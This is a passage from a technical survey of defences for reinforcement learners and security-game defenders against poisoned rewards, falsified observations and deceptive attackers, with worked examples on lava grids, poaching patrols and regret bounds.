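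This method fails if the attacker can falsify the state the victim perceives. The victim then can't solve each state separately, because it has to choose one response to all the states that could lie behind the same observation. McMahan and colleagues proved that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP. Their proof starts from problems in which an agent sees only an incomplete picture of the state, which were already known to be NP-hard. Any such problem becomes a defence problem if the attacker's only permitted move is to show the victim that incomplete picture. In practice, researchers often train neural networks against simulated attacks on their observations, which doesn't guarantee the best defence.

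False rewards are a problem for a different reason, because McMahan and colleagues score the victim on the rewards it receives after any tampering. If the attacker falsifies only the reported reward, their defence protects that reported reward and not the true one.

### A path between two unmonitored regions

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the method on a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells. The victim starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps. It earns 1 each time it enters or stays in the bottom-right corner and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest path takes 18 moves, so the highest possible total is 3.

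The attacker can tamper only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left. The victim's original path runs through the top-right region, where each kind of attack stops it from reaching the goal. Falsifying the victim's perceived position tricks it into lava and reduces its total to −100. Replacing its actions forces it into lava more often, for a total of −160. Moving it to other cells leaves it with a total of 0.

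The defender knows which regions are unmonitored. The defence algorithm finds a path that passes between them, so the attacker never gets a chance to act and the victim's total is 3 again.

The robust path is as short as the original one, so the victim loses nothing by taking it here. If the two regions met in the middle, every path to the goal would cross one of them, and the victim might do best to stay at the start and earn 0. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal defence may help little against a very powerful attacker. They recommend better detection, which reduces the number of manipulations the attacker can risk.

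### Inferring the true rewards from the cheapest attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, score the defender on the true rewards, although it sees only false ones. They assume that the attacker alters the rewards as little as possible. If $\dot R$ lists the true rewards and $\rho^{\pi}(R)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, the attacker solves

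$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R - \dot R \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi^{\dagger}}(R) \ \ge\ \rho^{\pi}(R) + \epsilon \ \text{ for every other deterministic policy } \pi.$$

The defender sees the solution $\hat R$. The target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the best one under these rewards, by a margin of at least $\epsilon$.

The attacker changes the rewards no more than it needs to. If it had to make an alternative look worse, it stopped once that alternative trailed the target by $\epsilon$. An alternative that trails by exactly $\epsilon$ may therefore have been better under the original rewards. The defender works out every set of original rewards from which the smallest sufficient change would have produced $\hat R$, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

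Suppose there are two actions, A with a true reward of 0.7 and B with a true reward of 0.3. The attacker wants the learner to choose B, so it makes B look better than A by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that does this moves both rewards by 0.25, so the learner sees 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If the learner knows the margin, it can infer that the original rewards were $0.45 + x$ and $0.55 - x$ for some $x \ge 0$. Choosing B more than half the time is risky, because $x$ could be large. Choosing each action half the time gives the best worst case, an average reward of 0.5 whatever $x$ is. A learner without a defence would always choose B and earn 0.3.

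For MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem that the defender can solve efficiently. They prove that the resulting policy's true score is never lower than its score under the false rewards, so the defender can compute a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards. In some environments, however, the defender would get a higher true score by adopting the attacker's target policy, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

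The defender usually has to guess the margin $\epsilon$. If its guess is too high and there was an attack, it finds the same policy as if it had known $\epsilon$. If its guess is too low, the only original rewards consistent with the guess are the ones it sees, so it concludes that nobody attacked and adopts the target policy. In the example, an attacker who knows that the defender allows for margins of up to 0.2 can use 0.3. The attacker then has to move each reward by 0.35 rather than 0.25, but the defence gives no protection.

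Guessing a very high margin lowers the defender's reward when nobody attacks. If the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, a defender who allows for any margin still chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.9.

The defence also depends on detecting exact ties. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence missed some of the altered alternatives and its score fell, though it still did better than no defence. An attacker could create the same problem on purpose by giving each alternative a slightly different margin, which would require only slightly larger changes to the rewards than the smallest successful attack.

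### Tuning the defence as the attacker adapts

An attacker who can choose its margin will learn which one works. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a defender that learns too. The game has $T$ rounds, with new true rewards in each. The attacker picks a margin and the defender picks a setting for its defence, such as its guess at the margin. The defender then sees the false rewards, computes a policy and, at the end of the round, learns the policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget and sees the defender's policy, its setting and the probabilities it used to choose that setting.

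The defender treats each setting as an action in a bandit problem and runs Exp3. Its regret is the difference between the total true score of the best fixed setting in hindsight and its own. With $D$ settings and $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T D \log D}$. For 20 settings and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, out of a maximum total score of 10,000.

If an adversary picks the true rewards, no defender can improve on $\sqrt{T}$, even with more information. Nika and colleagues found faster rates for true rewards drawn from the same distribution in every round. These rates also require the defender to see all the true rewards after each round and the probabilities with which the attacker chose its margin. The last column gives the value for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

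| True rewards | Attacker | Regret | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an adversary | Any | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| Random | Always uses the same margin | $\log T$ | 9 |
| Random | Learns with Hedge, a standard method that favours options that have done well | $T^{1/4}$ | 10 |
| Random | Learns with any of a broader class of methods | $T^{1/3}$ | 22 |

In a test environment with nine states and two actions, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds for both a defender with a fixed setting and a learner with no defence. Another learner ignored the false rewards and ran Exp3 on all 512 deterministic policies, using only the true scores. Its regret began to level off only very late. The defender that tuned its setting had only 20 options to compare and learned much faster. False rewards can thus help a defender who knows how the attacker produced them.

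The defender still needs a true score after every round, from feedback that the attacker cannot reach. Regret also compares the defender only with other settings of the same defence, so the defender can have low regret and still perform badly if none of those settings works well.

### Keeping within a safety limit when an opponent shares control

None of these defences keeps harm under a separate limit. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add such a limit for an opponent who shares control of the environment. Their example is a self-driving car that merges into a busy lane, where the other drivers react to what the car does. The next state depends on the agent's action, the opponent's action and random noise. With $J_r$ for the total reward and $J_u$ for a total safety score that must be at least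 $b$, the agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J_r(\pi,\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\nu}\ J_u(\pi,\nu) \ \ge\ b.$$

The opponent's policy $\nu$ appears in two separate minimums because the move that reduces the learner's reward the most need not be the most dangerous one. Suppose a rover can take a ridge or a valley, and the opponent can push it backwards, which mainly slows it down, or sideways, which can send it over an edge. The rover's safety score must be at least 5.

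| Route | Push | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Backwards | 2 | 8 |
| Ridge | Sideways | 8 | 3 |
| Valley | Backwards | 1 | 8 |
| Valley | Sideways | 6 | 6 |

The ridge is unsafe because a sideways push lowers its safety score to 3. The rover should take the valley, which guarantees a reward of 1.

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and safety into one score and adjusts the multiplier λ. Here the score is reward + λ × (safety score − 5). With λ = 1, the ridge scores 5 under a backwards push and 6 under a sideways one. An opponent who minimises this score pushes backwards, so the rover overlooks the danger on the ridge. The valley's worst score is 4, so the rover takes the ridge. With λ = 10, the rover chooses the valley, but the push that minimises the score there is now the sideways one. The rover therefore expects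 a reward of 6, although the opponent can reduce it to 1. When several routes are safe, such mistakes can make the rover choose the wrong one.

Even if the two minimums stay separate, the Lagrangian method has a deeper problem. It relies on strong duality, which means that the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as the original problem. This holds under mild conditions for ordinary constrained MDPs, where the combinations of states and actions that policies can produce form a convex set, so any blend of two achievable combinations is also achievable. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains that this set need not be convex when each policy faces its own worst-case environment. The best safe policy may then lie in a dent in the set, where no fixed exchange rate between reward and safety can select it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025),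 in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state example in which strong duality fails, though they note that the Lagrangian method might still find the best policy in some cases. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) adds that even with a fixed multiplier, the standard planning method for worst-case environments no longer works.

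Ganguly and colleagues replace the multiplier with a penalty that applies only to violations:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \Big[ J_r(\pi,\nu) - \lambda\,\big[\,b - J_u(\pi,\nu)\,\big]^{+} \Big].$$

With λ = 10, the ridge scores 2 under a backwards push and 8 − 20 = −12 under a sideways one, so its worst-case score now reflects the danger. In the valley, neither push breaks the limit, so the scores are just the rewards, 1 and 6, and the rover correctly expects 1. An unsafe policy gets a heavy penalty, but a safe one gets no credit for extra safety, which could otherwise hide a poor reward. The penalty has to be large enough, however, because with λ = 1 the rover would still take the ridge.

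Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, does not know the dynamics at the start. It repeats four steps:

1. From the data so far, it works out which models of the dynamics are plausible, in the same way that SafeOpt keeps confidence intervals around the safety function.
2. It chooses the agent's policy with the best penalised score against the worst opponent, using the most favourable plausible model. This optimism makes the agent explore.
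3. It chooses an opponent's policy that does the most damage to the agent's policy, using the least favourable plausible model.
4. It runs both policies in the real environment for an episode and adds the results to the data.

The learner thus uses the opponent in training for practice. The idea comes from *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which calls this opponent a "fictitious adversary". The paper's method has no safety limit. Policies trained this way often did better than ordinary ones, even when there was no opponent.

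Ganguly and colleagues proved that regret and positive violation are both sublinear if the dynamics are smooth and easy enough to learn. A larger penalty $\lambda$ raises the bound on regret but lowers the bound on violation. Ignoring other factors, the regret bound over $T$ episodes grows as $\lambda\sqrt{T}$, and their proof gives a violation bound that grows as $\sqrt{T} + T/\lambda$. For 10,000 episodes, a penalty of 10 gives bounds of 1,000 for regret and 1,100 for violation, while a penalty of 40 gives 4,000 and 350.

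The factors left out are large and include $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ depends on how sharply the dynamics and policies can change. If $C$ is 2, this factor is about 1,000 for ten steps and a million for twenty. When episodes are long, the theorem therefore guarantees little over any realistic number of them.

In simulation, RHC-UCRL balanced a pole on a moving cart while an opponent disturbed the speeds of both. It came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its safety cost below the limit of 30. The unconstrained version exceeded that limit from about episode 1,000 onwards. On a second task, swinging a pendulum upright, the unconstrained version earned more reward but stayed in the unsafe range. These tests show that the penalty works, but they compare RHC-UCRL only with a method that ignores safety.

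For a learner with poisoned feedback, the main limitation is that the algorithm is given the reward and safety functions in advance, so the opponent can change what happens but cannot falsify how the agent scores it. The algorithm also picks and records the opponent's moves during training, which is possible in a simulator or on a test track but not in real traffic. Although the regret bound compares policies by their worst case, the violation bound counts only the harm caused by the moves the algorithm picked for the opponent. A real opponent who found a more dangerous move during training could cause more harm than the bound allows.

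Ma and colleagues solve a related problem without a multiplier or a penalty. Their algorithm estimates the worst case for the reward and for each limit separately. If a policy breaks a limit, the algorithm improves the policy's worst-case safety. Otherwise, it improves the reward. On a small grid where the floor could turn slippery, it learned a longer path that stayed safe, while a method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest path past the obstacles. The algorithm gets close to the best safe policy, but the remaining error can grow in proportion to the range of environments it guards against.

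### If the model of the attacker is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a guarantee against a modelled attacker may be worthless against a real one. The path through the lava grid is safe only if the attacker cannot act in the monitored cells. A defender who slightly underestimates the margin in Banihashem and colleagues' model ends up with the policy the attacker wants. Nika and colleagues proved that even knowing the margin is not enough. If the attacker can switch between two poisoning methods and the defender does not know which one is in use, the defender's regret relative to one who does know can grow in proportion to $T$.

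Defenders can reply that the model does not have to be precise. If the designer assumes that the attacker only wants to do harm, the policy with the best worst case earns at least its guaranteed value against any attacker limited to the same manipulations, whatever that attacker wants. The designer can also allow for more manipulations than seem likely.

The price is caution. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, point out that policies trained for the strongest attack often do poorly when the attack is weak or absent. They study attackers who falsify the agent's observations, and prepare a small set of policies in advance, each suited to different attacks. The agent then picks one for each episode, with probabilities that Exp3 adjusts according to the rewards. With $n$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the average regret per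 episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{T}} + \text{Gap},$$

where Gap is the most that the agent could gain, against any attacker, from a policy outside the set. With five policies and 10,000 episodes, the first term is about 6% of the maximum reward. Liu and colleagues proved that the agent cannot simply use all possible policies instead, because no algorithm can then guarantee regret that is sublinear in $T$ and polynomial in the size of the problem. The method also needs honest rewards, since the agent uses them to judge which policy is working.

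The learner can also plan for several kinds of attacker at once. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), the defender of a network of small energy sources keeps a probability for each of several attacker profiles. It computes a response to the current mix of profiles, and a reinforcement learner adapts that response to live voltage readings. Such a defender doesn't need to know in advance which attacker it faces, but it can still be unprepared for one that fits none of its profiles.

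These replies handle an attacker's unknown aims much better than its unknown abilities, because a worst-case policy needs a correct limit on what the attacker can do but no information about what the attacker wants.

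## Security games, where the attacker's own choices are the feedback

A defender can plan for the worst without knowing what an attacker wants, but can usually do better by finding out. Researchers have studied how to find out mainly in *Stackelberg security games*, in which a defender has too few guards to protect every target. The defender commits to a random schedule that guards each target with a certain probability, called its coverage. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities but cannot tell where the guards will be on a given day. It then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on such games, according to *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019).

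The defender learns about the attacker's aims from the targets the attacker chooses. The attacker doesn't have to falsify any readings, because it can mislead the defender with real attacks that the defender records correctly.

### Learning what a poacher wants

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives an example with two areas of a park, one patrol and two equally likely types of poacher. The table shows what each type gains or loses.

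| | Succeeds in area 1 | Succeeds in area 2 | Caught in either area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The park gains 1 if it catches the poacher and loses 1 if it doesn't. Suppose it knows that it faces type A and patrols area 1 with probability 3/4 and area 2 with probability 1/4. Type A then expects

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3 - \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = 0 \ \text{ in area 1}, \qquad \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 0 \ \text{ in area 2}.$$

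The theory assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, because the defender can usually make the attacker prefer it by changing the schedule slightly. Type A therefore goes to area 1, and the park's expected payoff is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. With any more coverage in area 1, type A would move to area 2. Against type B, the park does best to split its patrols evenly, for an expected payoff of 0.

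If the park does not know the poacher's type, it can spend 60% of its patrol time in area 1 and 40% in area 2, and see where the poacher attacks. Type A expects a payoff of 0.6 in area 1 and −0.2 in area 2, while type B expects −0.2 and 0.2. An honest poacher therefore attacks area 1 if it is type A and area 2 if it is type B, so a single attack reveals its type.

With many targets and unknown payoffs, the defender needs more tests. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents CLINCH, a method that keeps a lower and an upper limit on the coverage each target should have. The defender tests a schedule in the middle of the remaining range and observes which target the attacker chooses. That target needs at least as much coverage as it had in the test, so CLINCH raises the target's lower limit. This inference works because the best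 schedule in these games also leaves the attacker with the lowest possible payoff. The number of attacks the defender must observe grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets $n$, whereas the best earlier method needed about $n^3$. For 20 targets, that is 20 attacks instead of 8,000, ignoring other factors.

A park can also learn from its existing records, as *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) did with poaching data from Uganda. Earlier researchers had noticed that a model could predict attacks well and still lead to poor patrols. This happens because a large number of attacks against a few patrol schedules is little help in predicting how poachers would respond to a new one, so the records have to cover many different schedules.

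### A poacher who pretends

Suppose a type A poacher attacks area 2 during the 60/40 test. The park concludes that it faces type B and splits its patrols evenly. A real type B would be indifferent between the two areas, so the type A poacher can attack area 1 every time without revealing its type. Its expected payoff is ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the park's payoff against it falls from 1/2 to 0. Averaged over both types, the park gets 0 instead of 1/4.

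Type B is a good disguise because its game with the park is *zero-sum*, meaning the poacher gains exactly what the park loses. The best schedule against such an attacker is the *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst case. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games, an attacker free to imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender then gains nothing from learning, because it could have computed that strategy from its own payoffs alone.

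Whatever type of attacker the defender believes it faces, it chooses a schedule that gives it at least its maximin payoff at the target it expects the attacker to choose. That target's coverage therefore cannot fall below a minimum, which is 1/2 for each area of the park. A maximin schedule can bring every target down to its minimum at once, so the attacker can choose the target it likes best.

This result also limits the damage, because the defender does no worse than if it had never tried to learn. But the result assumes that the attacker behaves like the imitated type forever, and it ignores what both sides gain or lose while the defender is learning.

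In other Stackelberg games, the follower's best fake payoffs may be harder to find. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed that a follower can make the leader settle on an outcome only if it gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. To induce such an outcome, the follower can respond to every other leader strategy in the way that hurts the leader most, but these responses may not fit any set of payoffs, which could expose the deception. They proved that the follower can always compute, in polynomial time, fake payoffs that lead to the best outcome it can induce. If several strategies would then be equally good for the leader, the follower can adjust the fake payoffs so that only one is best, at an arbitrarily small loss to itself.

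One of their examples resembles bargaining. The follower has a safe option that always pays it 0.01, so the leader only has to offer it 0.01 and keeps 0.99. If the follower acts as though the safe option paid 0.99, the leader has to offer 0.99 and keeps 0.01. This deception can multiply the follower's payoff by any factor if its true safe option pays little enough.

### Committing to a rule in advance

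The park can defend itself by announcing beforehand how it will respond to each apparent type. If the poacher acts like type A, the park patrols 75/25 as before. If the poacher acts like type B, the park covers area 1 with probability 50.25% and area 2 with 49.75%. A real type B then slightly prefers area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must also attack area 2, where it expects about −0.33, so it does better to act honestly and get 0. The park's average payoff is 0.2475, almost the 0.25 it would get from honest poachers.

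Gan and colleagues call such a rule a policy and measure it by its *efficiency*. They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative, which in this example means adding 1 to the park's payoffs. For each attacker type, they then divide the defender's payoff when attackers imitate whichever type suits them by its payoff if they were honest. The efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. A park that ignores deception gets 1 instead of 1.5 from a type A poacher, an efficiency of 67%. The rule above has an efficiency of 99.5%, which is its ratio for type B.

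If the defender can list the possible types, it can compute the most efficient rule as follows.

1. Guess an efficiency, say 90%, and order the types from the one against which the defender does best to the one against which it does worst.
2. For each type in turn, find the lowest coverage of each target that still gives the defender 90% of its honest payoff and does not tempt any earlier type to imitate this one.
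3. See which target the current type would attack at these levels of coverage. Direct it to that target, with no more coverage anywhere than in the ordinary best schedule for that type.
4. If the finished rule reaches 90%, try a higher efficiency. If it doesn't, no rule can, so try a lower one.

The computation takes polynomial time, and under the resulting rule every type does best by being honest. In general Stackelberg games, finding the most efficient rule is NP-hard.

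When the defender cannot list the types, Gan and colleagues suggest that it keep the ordinary best schedule but randomly choose which of the equally attractive targets to steer the attacker towards. An impostor then can't count on being steered to the target it prefers. In the park, a type A poacher posing as type B would have to attack each area half the time and would average 1/3, which is less than the 1 it gets from an unprepared park but more than the 0 it gets by being honest.

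How much these rules help depends on which types the attacker can plausibly imitate. Gan and colleagues tested them on randomly generated games, for instance with 10 guards, 50 targets and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, ignoring deception reduced the defender's utility very little. When one of them was the zero-sum type, the loss was large, and the best rule sometimes recovered nearly all of it. The randomised rule usually came somewhere in between. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, also found significant losses from this kind of imitation in experiments. The zero-sum type is hard to rule out in practice, since it describes an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible.

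These rules depend on small differences in payoff that a real attacker may not notice. Under the 50.25/49.75 schedule, a real type B poacher prefers area 2 by only 0.01, so it might well attack area 1 by mistake. If the park excuses such mistakes, a type A poacher can pose as a careless type B, attack each area half the time and get an average payoff of about 0.33.

Even against an honest type A, the park's payoff depends on how the poacher breaks a tie. With patrols at 75/25, the park gets 1/2 if the poacher chooses area 1 and −1/2 if the poacher chooses area 2, so a poacher who picks at random reduces the average to 0. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an attacker's small random errors shrink towards zero, the defender's payoff from a fixed schedule approaches the average over the tied targets, not the payoff from the one best for the defender.

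The usual remedy, a tiny change to the schedule, does not help if the attacker can't tell the difference. A larger change does help, but it reduces the park's payoff. With patrols at 70/30, type A expects 0.2 in area 1 and −0.07 in area 2, which gives it a clearer reason to choose area 1, but the park gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. In simulations of two computer networks with decoys, Rahman and colleagues found that defences planned for an imperfect attacker did 46% to 175% better than standard ones, even when the defender had misjudged how the attacker makes decisions.

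### Attackers who give up gains now for later ones

An attacker may need to keep up its pretence only briefly. Suppose the park tests once with patrols at 60/40, infers the poacher's type from the attack, and then commits permanently to the best schedule for that type. A type B poacher can attack area 1 in the test, which lowers its payoff by 0.4 in that round. The park concludes that the poacher is type A and patrols 75/25. The poacher then attacks area 2 in every later round for an expected payoff of 0.5, leaving the park with −0.5 per round, below its maximin payoff of 0.

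The park can discourage this by waiting before it acts on what it has learned. A poacher who might be caught for good or leave the area cares less about distant payoffs. If the chance of staying in the game is 90% per round, the poacher's discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose the park splits its patrols evenly after the test and changes to its final schedule only $D$ rounds after the test. A type A poacher who poses as type B gives up 0.8 in the test and gains 1 per round from round $D$ onwards. Today, that gain is worth

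$$\gamma^{D} + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 1$, this is 9, so the poacher lies. For $D = 24$, it is just under 0.8, so the poacher is honest. The same delay deters type B from posing as type A. But a poacher with $\gamma = 0.99$ requires a delay of 481 rounds. Against type A, the park gives up 0.5 in every round it waits, or about 240 in total.

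Haghtalab and colleagues use this idea in general. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the defender waits about

$$D = T_\gamma \log\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}, \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

rounds before using any observation, the attacker never has a reason to give up more than $\varepsilon$ in a round. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the delay is 70 rounds. The defender can then treat the attacker as honest apart from small errors. CLINCH copes with these by lowering each of its limits by a small margin.

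The defender can use the best schedule found so far while it waits out the delay between tests. This gives regret of order $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$, ignoring some logarithmic factors. With 10 targets and 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 190 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\gamma = 0.999$, it exceeds the largest possible loss.

If the defender doesn't know $\gamma$, it can run several copies of CLINCH with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use the reliable answers from the copies with long delays to correct the others. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted this from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, where the copies that act less often are exposed to less corruption.

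Delay doesn't work if the attacker is as patient as the defender. Suppose a seller offers the same item to the same buyer in every round, and the buyer values it at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. Under the No Learning Theorem from economics, no pricing rule that reacts to the buyer's behaviour can beat that fixed price. If the seller lowered the price after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 would have a reason to refuse.

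Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, found that pricing is an exception. In Stackelberg games with random follower payoffs, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows. In their proof, the leader plays its best fixed strategy in every round but the last, when it exploits what it has learned. A follower that lied would lose payoff in all the earlier rounds and could gain from the lie only in the last.

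In the park, two rounds are enough. The park splits its patrols 60/40 in the first round and changes to 75/25 in the second only if the poacher attacked area 1.

- Type A would lose 0.8 by attacking area 2 first and would gain only 0.6 in the second round.
- Type B would lose 0.4 by attacking area 1 first and would gain only 0.3.

Both types are therefore honest, and the park averages 0.15 in the second round. No fixed schedule can average more than 0.

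The gain in this proof comes from a single round, no matter how many are played. The leader also needs to know how likely each type is. Albert and colleagues note that learning generally doesn't help if the leader wants to maximize its worst-case payoff instead of its average payoff.

A second way to limit the deception is to assume that the follower can afford only so much of it. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who sets incentives, as a tax authority or an insurer does, and sees the follower's actions with some noise. The follower's budget $C_T$ limits the total squared difference between its actions and those that would serve it best in each round. They proved that the leader's worst-case regret is of order

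$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\ T\}\},$$

and that no learning rule can improve on this. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 9 with no manipulation and 1,000 with a budget of 1,000, ignoring constants. The leader cannot avoid this by learning more accurately, because the better it distinguishes two similar types, the more one of them can gain by imitating the other. With a poorly chosen learning rule, a little manipulation can even help the leader by cancelling out part of the rule's own bias.

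Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, computed the best strategies for both sides when the attacker can deceive the defender over a fixed number of rounds. In their experiments, a defender who accounted for deception lost significantly less than one who did not.

A leader can also deceive a follower who learns. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower chooses its actions with the bandit algorithm UCB. The leader first plays so that one action yields high rewards, then changes its strategy once the follower favours that action. All the rewards are genuine, but the follower's average for that action still includes the early ones, so it stays too high for a while. In some games, the leader cannot gain from this.

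### Evidence from real parks and networks

None of these studies documents a real attacker who chose targets to mislead a defender's learning. Gan and colleagues used randomly generated games. Rahman and colleagues took the vulnerabilities in their networks from a public database but simulated the attackers. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* used real poaching records to compare ways of predicting attacks.

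Poachers may not attempt this kind of deception. According to *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), they attack often, put little effort into each attack and generally do not watch the patrols closely beforehand. A park also has many poachers at once. If one deliberately hunts in a poor area to mislead the patrols, only that poacher catches less, while all the others benefit from the misdirected patrols. A single organised group that attacks the same network for years would have more to gain from deception.

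The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such deception is rare. Gan and colleagues point out that an attacker who consistently imitates another type cannot be distinguished from a real attacker of that type. A park's records would therefore look the same in both cases.

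## Do the guarantees hold when the opponent reacts to the learner?

Many of the guarantees so far bound regret. The usual calculation works out what a single fixed action would have earned given the rewards that occurred. This can be wrong if the opponent reacts to the learner, because the opponent would have responded differently to different choices. For example, a park that had patrolled other areas would have faced different attacks.

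Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a better comparison. They write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$, so it can depend on every action the learner has taken so far. Ordinary regret is then

$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second term replaces the current action with $y$ but keeps the rest of the learner's history. This describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to what the learner did while the learner secretly does something else. *Policy regret* replaces the whole history:

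$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by playing $y$ in every round, with the opponent reacting to those plays. If the opponent is oblivious, meaning that its choices don't depend on the learner's actions, policy regret equals standard regret.

### One mistake, punished for ever

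Suppose a rover chooses between two routes on each of 100 days. If it goes left on the first day, the opponent sets the loss on both routes to 1 for every later day. If the rover goes right on the first day, it never loses anything.

A rover that starts on the left loses 99. Its ordinary regret is zero because the other route was just as bad on each of those days, but its policy regret is 99 because a rover that always went right would have lost nothing.

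Against any learner, an opponent can work out which action the learner is most likely to take first, then punish it in every later round if it starts with that action. With $k$ actions, this happens with probability at least $1/k$, so the learner's expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/k$, or about 100,000 for ten actions and a million rounds. No bandit algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

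The two scores can even rank learners in opposite orders. In an example from Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, the reward depends on the learner's two previous actions:

- If they were the same, repeating that action earns 0.5 and switching earns 1.
- If they were different, every action earns 0.

Over 100 rounds, a learner that always plays A earns about 50. Its policy regret is zero, but its ordinary regret is about 50 because playing B would have earned 1 in any single round. A learner that alternates between A and B earns almost nothing, but its ordinary regret is about zero because nothing else would have earned more.

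Low ordinary regret provably brings low policy regret if the opponent is itself a learner with low regret whose strategy depends only weakly on its most recent observations. Exp3 is one such learner. An attacker who only wants to do harm need not meet these conditions.

### Opponents with a limited memory

An opponent has memory $m$ if the loss it sets depends only on the learner's current action and the $m$ actions before it. A cost for switching between actions, for example, amounts to an opponent with memory 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed how to turn any learner with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret against such an opponent, by having it switch actions less often:

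1. Divide the rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$.
2. Let the learner pick one action and repeat it for a whole batch. After the first $m$ rounds, the opponent remembers only that action, so it responds as if the learner had always played it.
3. At the end of the batch, give the learner the average loss, which it treats as the feedback from a single round.

If $R(J)$ bounds the original learner's regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

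$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term grows with the batch size, because each wrong choice now lasts for $\tau$ rounds. The second term covers the start of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to earlier actions. The last term covers an incomplete final batch.

For Exp3, a batch size of order $T^{1/3}$ gives policy regret of order $(m+1)\,T^{2/3}$, where $m$ is the number of past rounds the opponent remembers. With two actions and a million rounds, each batch lasts 47 rounds. The bound is about 43,000 for $m = 1$ and 234,000 for $m = 10$, whereas Exp3's ordinary regret is at most about 3,100. If the opponent remembers 47 rounds or more, the theorem gives no guarantee at this batch size. A designer who knows that $m$ is 10 can lower the bound to 87,000 by using batches of about 350 rounds. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that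 the rate $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible for bandits.

Batches are badly suited to safe exploration because the learner ignores its feedback until the batch ends. If it tries a dangerous action, it repeats that action for 47 rounds in a row.

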